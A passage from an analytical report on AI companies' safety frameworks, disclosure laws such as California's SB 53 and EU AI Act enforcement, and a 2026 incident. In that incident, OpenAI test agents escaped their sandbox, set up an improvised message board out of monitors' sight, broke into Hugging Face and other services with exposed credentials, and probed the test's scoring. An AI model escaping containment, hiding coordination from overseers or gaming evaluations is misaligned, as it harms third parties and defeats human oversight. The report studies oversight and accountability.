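G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, earned its 90% by committing to annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, so its fit with SaferAI's criteria is not surprising. Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year but confined it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer would check whether Anthropic had carried out a risk assessment, but not whether the assessment was right. None of the twelve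 companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks rather than their practices, so a company could score well while ignoring its framework, or badly because its careful work was poorly documented. They also gave credit for planned processes without judging their quality. A promise to hire an auditor counted even if the company might choose an incompetent one.

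Stelling and colleagues are fairly sympathetic to the companies' reasons for wording their frameworks loosely. If a framework is mainly a way for a developer to work out how to manage new risks, loose wording lets the developer correct mistakes, while rigid commitments could tie it to tests that turn out to measure the wrong thing. But legislators increasingly treat the same documents as promises to the public, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current texts suit experimentation better than accountability. That seems right, so readers should not take a framework as a forecast of what the company will do in a difficult case.

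### Changes that readers do not hear about

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored, so its 34% score applies to a policy no longer in force. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure how many such changes readers could learn about from the developers themselves.

He collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer published about its revisions. For twelve pairs of consecutive versions, he traced each commitment in the older version to its counterpart in the newer one and looked for new commitments. This produced 710 entries. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how strongly the wording bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. He did not count rewording that kept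 the same force.

Each material change was rated yes, no or partly on whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

| Change to the framework | What the developer's account disclosed | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: "do not release" a high-risk model becomes "deploy with mitigations" | The change, in those words | Announced |
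| Microsoft: discussion of improvements at least every twelve months instead of every six | That it was "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI: a commitment to continue enabling external research and government access becomes a discretionary clause on outside evaluation | Nothing about this change | Silent |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. Zhu's strict version counts partly announced changes as silent, and his lenient version does not:

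strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the revision. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both kinds, is 64% (252/392), and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30% (118/392). The other four pairs were all xAI's, and xAI published no account of those revisions.

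The strict rate depends partly on how finely one divides a document, because one changelog line may cover a section with several commitments. When Zhu counted by section instead, treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

#### Which way the commitments moved

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Some of the changes removed numbers. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In the next version it compared progress with "historical rates", without a figure, and it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

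The 75% figure alone gives too bleak an impression because it leaves out 173 commitments that developers added, about a third of them in a single revision by Meta. If additions count as strengthening, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Additions and weakenings are hard to compare, though, since adding a commitment to hold a meeting does not make up for removing one to stop training.

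Zhu also found that weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52% on the strict measure and 33% against 30% on the lenient one. The strict result is the most damaging for the developers, because it suggests that they advertise improvements and keep quiet about retreats. But they were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change completely. Most of the strict gap arose because they more often mentioned a weakened commitment's general subject without making clear that the commitment had become weaker.

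Even that difference rests on few cases, since the sample contains only 54 strengthenings with an account, and four of the eight pairs had four or fewer. Zhu does not infer an intention to conceal. Changelog writers may simply be proud of the new parts.

#### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model from Anthropic first classified all 710 entries, following a written codebook. Zhu, the only human coder, then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. He had the model repeat the classification three times, re-examined the 249 entries on which any run disagreed with him, and gave a sample of fifty to two other Claude models.

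These checks lowered the strict headline rate from 67% to 64% and the lenient one from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partly announced. The two other models' agreement with his final choice among the three categories was only about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. On the sample they coded, though, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes, so different readers would probably shift the strict rate by a few points.

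Anthropic's models graded Anthropic's own policies as well as other companies'. The grades do not appear to favor Anthropic. In its revision from version 2.2 to 3.0, 93% of the changes to existing commitments were graded as weakenings, one of the highest shares in the study.

The strict figure seems solid enough to conclude that readers can't tell how a framework changed from the developer's account alone. There is much less evidence that developers are especially quiet about changes that weaken a framework.

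#### Listing every change

Long explanations did not seem to reduce the rate of silent changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and explained at length why the company was giving up its commitment to pause unilaterally, yet 67% of the material changes were silent under the strict measure. One of these silent changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's changelog for version 3.1 of its framework had 358 words in six items, and its strict rate of 48% was the lowest of the eight pairs. Rates tended to be lower where developers listed more separate items, although eight pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

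Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. California and the European Union already require some explanation of changes, but a developer can explain why it revised a framework without identifying every change. A redline, which marks every difference between two versions, would meet the proposed requirement. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one of the five in full and found five material changes, all shown in the redline. On the strict measure, a reader who had only Anthropic's other notes on that revision would have missed two of them.

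A redline marks a corrected comma as prominently as an abandoned threshold, so a developer could bury an important change among trivial ones. The developer would also have to publish the redline for the right pair of documents. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. In one, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models its framework covered, so the framework no longer covered a model that only equaled the best available.

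A duty to list every change to a safety framework would take little effort to meet, since any word processor can compare two documents, and it would not require access to secrets. It would make it harder to weaken commitments unnoticed, but it would not make any commitment stronger or easier to check.

### Outside scorecards

Several organisations grade developers on a wider range of evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

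The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger points. Some now made a pause conditional on what competitors did. This fits the direction of change Zhu found, and it involves the commitments that would burden a developer most. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

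The grades depend heavily on the companies' own statements. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Four of the nine companies did not return its questionnaire. Some indicators measure agreement with a point of view more than safety practice. One records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, and another records whether it answered the institute's own survey.

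*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored developers on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use their models after release. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This may be partly because the researchers revised the indicators for the first time and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta, which both editions covered, fell from 60 to 31. Adding companies did not cause that drop, though revising the indicators may have contributed to it.

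Scorecards make it easier to compare companies and give them some reason to compete on disclosure. However, a scorer who accepts official reports as true does not verify them, and a reader who sees a C+ from a panel of professors may assume that someone has checked the company's claims.

### Did the commitments change what companies do?

Developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required it. People who spoke to Transformer in 2024 called the voluntary White House commitments a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see early versions of possible rules in practice.

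Publishing a document is a limited change in practice, and evidence of deeper change is harder to find. Wang and colleagues found that companies which signed the White House commitments earlier tended to score higher. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. But these companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) had large research staffs and plenty to publish, and they might have tested their models just as thoroughly without promising anything. Nobody set up a system to monitor the companies after they signed, so there is little to compare their later conduct with.

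The prospect of enforcement may explain recent improvements to the frameworks better than the voluntary pledge does. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

Spending on a safety promise is better evidence of sincerity than the promise's wording, because an insincere company would have no reason to spend the money. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring in August 2026 had a computing overhead of about 20%. That is a real expense, but the security breach that summer may have prompted the monitoring more than anything in the framework did.

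Perhaps the best single example is a goal that Anthropic set itself in February 2026. The company already paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. It undertook to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that would find ways past its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all those outsiders combined. It said it would judge success by comparing the two sets of findings in a report, and that it had only "moderate confidence" it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October, having built an automated system and compared it with the bounty programmes it ran against its biological-weapons safeguards between April and September.

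Anthropic set this test, ran it and declared that it had passed. It may have wanted such a system anyway. But unlike most of the commitments in the frameworks, the goal had a date and a measure of success, and the company could have publicly failed to meet it.

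## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires three regular declarations from these developers: the framework itself, a report with each new model, and a confidential summary of the risks from using models inside the company.

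### What California requires developers to declare

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and outside assessment. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), that developers simply had to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A developer with weak thresholds can therefore comply, as long as it covers every subject and follows its own rules.

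The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
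- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers do not have to report on the risk that criminals will use a model to defraud thousands of people one at a time, even though this would do serious harm.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. These summaries cover only the assessments carried out under the developer's own framework, so SB 53 requires testing only to the extent that the framework does.

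Developers send the confidential summaries to Cal OES every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate in writing. They must also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

| Declaration | Who reads it | Official duty to review it |
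|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public, with redactions | None |
| Report with each model | The public, with redactions | None |
| Internal-use risk summary | Cal OES staff with a need to know | None |
| Critical safety incident report | Cal OES, which may pass it on | Cal OES must review it |

### What developers may withhold

A developer may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. That text would help an investigator who already suspected something, but the act gives no official a routine right to read it, so outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result.

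Access to the internal-use summaries is even more limited. They are exempt from California's public records law. The act lets Cal OES and the Attorney General send incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but this permission does not cover the summaries. From 2027 Cal OES must also give the Legislature and the Governor an annual, anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed, but that report does not include the summaries either, so perhaps nobody outside Cal OES will ever read one.

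### The false-statement clause

SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks.

Neither prohibition applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that reported the result of a careful evaluation and later learned that it was flawed would probably be protected. A developer that sincerely believed in its safeguards but had never tested them would have acted in good faith, but would struggle to show that its claim was reasonable.

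The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It covers false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. It applies only to large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the act but faces no fine under it.

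### Late amendments to the bill

An earlier version of SB 53 was considerably tougher. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had approved the bill by ten votes to none before its sponsors narrowed it to meet objections. By the committee's next hearing, on 11 September 2025, the changes included the following:

| Provision | Earlier version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
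| False statements | No exception for good faith | Exception for reasonable statements in good faith |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |

The amended text had appeared only late the previous week, so the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless the Legislature amended it further. The governor signed the bill 18 days after the hearing.

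The good-faith exception is easy to defend. If an honest mistake could cost $10 million, a developer's lawyers would advise it to say as little as possible, and the public would learn less. The other changes are harder to justify in combination. By the earlier calculation, when a false statement gains a developer $10 million, cutting the fine from $10 million to $1 million raises the detection probability needed for honesty from 50% to 91%. The same round of amendments removed the audits, which would have been the most direct way to detect false statements. (Whether any cap of this size deters is a larger matter, which depends on what else a developer stands to lose.)

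### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was also stronger than a disclosure law at first. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the version legislators had passed in June would bar the release of models that posed certain risks and require developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents to the public.

A ban on releasing dangerous models requires somebody to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous, a decision that a disclosure duty can avoid. If the developer decides, the ban depends on another declaration by the developer. If the state decides, it needs people who can test the model.

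New York's governor signed the act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, writing for an association of privacy professionals, describe New York and California as the first states to impose transparency requirements on frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites both laws as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and the American Enterprise Institute describes the state laws in terms of transparency, frameworks and incident reports. A developer in New York, as in California, mainly has to explain how it manages risk. Illinois departs most clearly from this pattern by adding an independent audit.

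### The European Union

The EU's AI Act also starts with documentation requirements. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the European Commission expects companies that provide general-purpose models to document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers of the most advanced models, which the act describes as posing systemic risk, must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

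Companies can meet these duties by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, or they can show that they comply by other means. Signatories with the most advanced models commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which the Code defines as one that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR's 2025 framework template). The phrase is vague, but it gives a regulator grounds to object that a framework is too weak. California's Attorney General can object that a developer broke its framework or left out a required subject, but has no comparable standard for judging the contents.

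OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the European Code. The public text is the same in both jurisdictions, but the European Commission can ask for the material behind it.

European declarations also have to stay current for longer. OpenAI promises to update a model's safety report if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, but only for models covered by the EU act. It also promises to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. California requires a new report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model.

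#### Powers to check

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover. It can also order changes. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) adds that the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation and cut off the company's access to the EU market. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

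These are powers of verification in the strict sense. An official who runs a test on the model, or asks an engineer whether a test took place, obtains evidence that does not depend on the text of the company's report. (The company may still influence it, for example by deciding which version of the model to provide.)

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Each is titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they are less simple than the title suggests. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. Mätzler, who represents model providers in Europe, found the office very cooperative before August. He reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies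 to have finished preparing.

A company's answer to such a request is still an attestation, but it is more useful than a published framework because the regulator chooses the question and the company cannot simply leave out an awkward subject. To verify the answers, the regulator needs staff to compare them with other evidence.

Stan put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. McNeil reported three days later that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. The figures may describe different groups, but either is small for a body that oversees developers from the United States and China as well as Europe. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, which should help it decide what to investigate. With potential fines this large, it can deter false statements without testing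 every model, but it does need to test some in ways that companies cannot predict.

### A dispute over risk tiers

On 14 September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The accusation concerns the framework OpenAI published in May, which covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

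For three of the four, OpenAI described risk tiers. At the lowest tier for loss of control, a model reliably completes complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. At the highest tier, it outperforms leading human experts on most complex projects and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out its escape from human control.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. Their system cards had no sections for the four categories. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies were free to choose their rules but then had to follow them.

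OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. In its system cards, the company had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which was also at issue in the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI called that framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements.

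#### What the framework commits OpenAI to

OpenAI commits to using tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable". It describes its work on harmful manipulation as exploratory and sets out no tiers for it. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory. OpenAI never explicitly promises to publish a tier for every model, so the missing labels are probably the weaker part of the complaint. For cyber risk, readers learn about as much from knowing that Astra is "critical" as they would from a tier.

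The complaint about loss of control is harder to answer. In the framework, OpenAI states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, records the results of its assessments in a report on each model, and publishes details at launch, in a system card or elsewhere. SB 53 separately requires OpenAI to publish a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment made under the framework. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI assessed the three models, contains no assessment of loss of control.

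If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the newer framework, the public should be able to find a summary. If it did not, it appears to have departed from its own account of its practice. It might still have a defence, for example that an assessment was not yet practicable, or that the system cards report relevant tests under other names. Its reply to Forlini did not identify any such tests.

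The February dispute was mostly about what a sentence meant. The September dispute is partly about wording too, but it also raises the factual question of whether anyone at OpenAI carried out the loss-of-control assessment before each launch. Someone with access to the company's records could probably answer that in an afternoon. The Midas Project doesn't have that access, and SB 53 does not require OpenAI to grant it to anyone.

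#### Which promises the law covers

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the act. This gives a company a reason to put the promises it is surest to keep in that document and its more ambitious ones elsewhere. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. An OpenAI announcement also describes the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* as focused on specific regulatory obligations.

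This may be innocent, since laws define risk differently and a company can reasonably want one document that matches them. The act also partly covers the older Preparedness Framework, because a materially false statement about managing catastrophic risk is illegal wherever a developer makes it. But if OpenAI simply failed to keep a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had not broken its legal framework.

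### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

Three weeks before the Midas Project's accusation, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the state's disclosure rules did not cover it.

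The act's definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain the gap. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the disaster is on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. A break-in at another company that injures nobody does not fit easily into any of these categories. Late amendments in 2025 narrowed the definition by confining certain categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

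OpenAI proposed that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the act to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. The company argued that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to an August article in Fortune (2026).

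The proposal would close a real gap, and it is some evidence that disclosure laws can improve as experience accumulates. It is also narrow. It fits the type of accident that OpenAI had just had and already admitted to. None of the changes that Constantin lists would let California inspect a developer's monitoring or test its models, so the state would still learn of an incident mainly because a company had noticed it and reported it. (In November California sued OpenAI over the July attack.)

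### The case for starting with disclosure

Supporters of SB 53 mostly argue that disclosure is the right thing to require first, not that it is enough. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" and argues that it holds developers to safety commitments. Brookings describes California's hope that disclosure will build the "information infrastructure" for later AI policy.

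Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar case from a libertarian position. It argues that SB 53 is better than SB 1047, the broader bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, because a narrow law leaves room for experiment while giving the state data on emerging risks. It also says SB 53's value will depend on how the state implements it.

Singer and colleagues hope that California's experience will also inform federal policy, and note that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. This is evidence that other legislators find the model attractive, but it is too early to know whether it works.

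The argument depends on useful evidence reaching the people who write the rules, and SB 53 has had mixed results in this respect. Its framework requirement gave the Midas Project a text to hold OpenAI to, as the law's supporters had hoped. But the incident that did most to expose a weakness in the law became public because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The list of reports that officials may send to the Legislature also omits the summaries of internal risk, which may be the most informative documents produced under the act.

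#### Testing "trust but verify"

Singer and colleagues take the label "trust but verify" from Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Singer also worked on. The label overstates what SB 53 contains. Under the act, companies manage their own risks and disclose them, but its text does not clearly give officials the power to verify those disclosures.

Cal OES receives documents and must review incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the act's definitions. In doing so, it must consider whether outsiders can tell which companies and models the law covers, which is the act's only reference to verification. The act does not authorise any official to test a model, visit a developer, question its staff or demand the evidence behind a summary. The Attorney General has general powers to investigate suspected violations of state law, but these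 are useful mainly once someone suspects a violation.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reached much the same conclusion two months after the act became law. It argued that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI was campaigning against making SB 53 the national standard, so it had reason to emphasise the law's weaknesses, but the act's text supports its argument here. The paper also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

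One could defend the label by using "verify" more loosely, to mean that outsiders compare a company's conduct with its published commitments. Outsiders can do this for public conduct, such as releasing a model without a promised report, but not for most of what happens inside the company.

The phrase fits the European system better, at least on paper, because the AI Office can obtain its own evidence. For California it describes an aim, as Singer and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call for a "robust verification ecosystem". Cal OES already has some expertise, since Michael Chen, one of their co-authors, now works there. If Cal OES finds a developer's summary implausible, it can ask for more information, but SB 53 does not oblige the developer to answer.

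## The OpenAI incidents of 2026 and how declarations go wrong

A duty to answer a regulator's questions helps only if the company knows the answers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, and OpenAI did not find out until 20 July. If Cal OES had asked on 14 July whether OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, OpenAI could truthfully have said it knew of no such case.

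### Lies, omissions and ignorance

A declaration can mislead because the declarant lies, leaves something out, or does not know the truth, and readers often can't tell which. Suppose a system card leads readers to believe that a model never escaped its test environment, when it did. The developer may have knowingly denied the escape, described the environment at length but left the escape out, or failed to notice the escape.

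Penalties can deter lying, because a liar knows the truth and can weigh the gain against the risk. Omissions are harder to punish, since there may be no false sentence to quote. The law first has to specify what the developer must report, as a tax form does for each type of income, so that leaving something out becomes a false answer. If the developer doesn't know the truth, someone has to investigate.

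A large enough fine might make the developer look. In the earlier calculation, G was the gain from a false statement, F the fine and p the detection probability. Suppose there is also a chance q that the developer has a problem it hasn't noticed, and that an investigation costing c would certainly find it. A developer that does not investigate makes its reassuring statement and expects G − qp(G + F). One that investigates and admits what it finds expects (1 − q)G − c. Investigating pays only if

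p ≥ G/(G + F) + c/(q(G + F)).

The first term is the old threshold for deterring a lie, and the second is the extra detection probability needed to make a developer investigate. With a gain of 10 and a fine of 90, lying is no longer profitable once the detection probability reaches 10%. If an investigation costs 2 and there is a 10% chance of a hidden problem, the developer will investigate only if the detection probability reaches 30%. If the chance of a problem is 2%, the threshold rises to 110%, so the developer would not investigate even if detection were certain.

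A fine of 990 would bring the last figure down to 11%, but only if the law fined honest mistakes as well as lies. If it punishes only people who knew the truth, a developer can protect itself by not investigating, because it cannot be punished for hiding what it never learned. California's SB 53 partly avoids this by excusing a false statement only if it was both sincere and reasonable. Even so, outsiders are least likely to detect a problem that the developer has not noticed, because they usually learn of problems from insiders.

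### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had tested them without some of the safeguards its public products use. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes how agents escaped on 8 July through a flaw in the software that supplied their code packages. The agents found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet, used them to get into Hugging Face's systems, and took control of parts of its production systems. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but an internal research model carried out most of the activity.

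In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it conducted such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The office also alleges that OpenAI claimed its sandboxes were strong enough to prevent real-world damage.

By OpenAI's own account, there had been several warnings:

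- By 26 May, agents had used the package software to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of the package software. They took it offline and tightened the restrictions on agents.
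- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance, so it is hard to say whether "OpenAI" knew. If those leaders had signed a statement on 7 July that the agents had no way to coordinate, they would have been sincere, but some of their staff could have corrected them. A fine might help here by giving the company a reason to pass warnings up to whoever signs, but it would help much less with a flaw that nobody in the company had noticed.

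### How OpenAI found out

According to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent system. It did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's systems. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face again. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had also found the address of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation. After comparing their findings, the two companies concluded that they were probably looking at the same incident.

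California, however, alleges that by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The accounts differ on how much OpenAI worked out for itself, but in both, OpenAI failed to recognise the attack while it was happening and needed the victim's evidence to identify it a week later.

OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Several details in that first post, by OpenAI (2026), look different in light of later evidence.

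| OpenAI's post of 21 July | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| The tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" | Agents in OpenAI's research environment had reached the internet by 26 May |
| OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" | The alert concerned activity inside OpenAI, and evidence from Hugging Face linked it to the attack |
| The models were after the test's solutions | They could already produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked |
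| A "pre-release model" took part | OpenAI had never intended to release it |

The account of the models' motive was probably an honest mistake, since Hugging Face reached the same conclusion. OpenAI corrected the description of the model a week later in a dated update. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, labels a claim "corrected" when a later dated statement changes it. That is much better for readers than a silent revision, because they can see what the company used to say.

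The sentence about internal discovery is closer to an omission. OpenAI's team did discover something internally, but the sentence immediately follows a description of the Hugging Face break-in, so most readers would conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack. Whoever wrote "highly isolated" may have been describing the design without knowing what happened in May.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. The same day, Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, said that an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems, as Fortune (2026) confirmed. OpenAI later specified that the agent had broken into a Modal customer's application and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff traced the message boards back to May.

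OpenAI conceded in August that, with hindsight, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". There is little reason to doubt this, because it was embarrassing and legally risky to admit. The company also stated that the incident had no impact on customer data. That may well be true, but on Townsend's argument, an inspector should check reassuring reports like this first.

### What the victim and the investigators found

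Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from its systems and found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Dubach. Its technical account came out four weeks before OpenAI's and, unlike OpenAI's, included specific lines of code, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Forlini adds that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own systems, not their reasoning or what they had done inside OpenAI.

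METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, had access to some of that record. OpenAI invited them to examine the agents' behaviour, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning.

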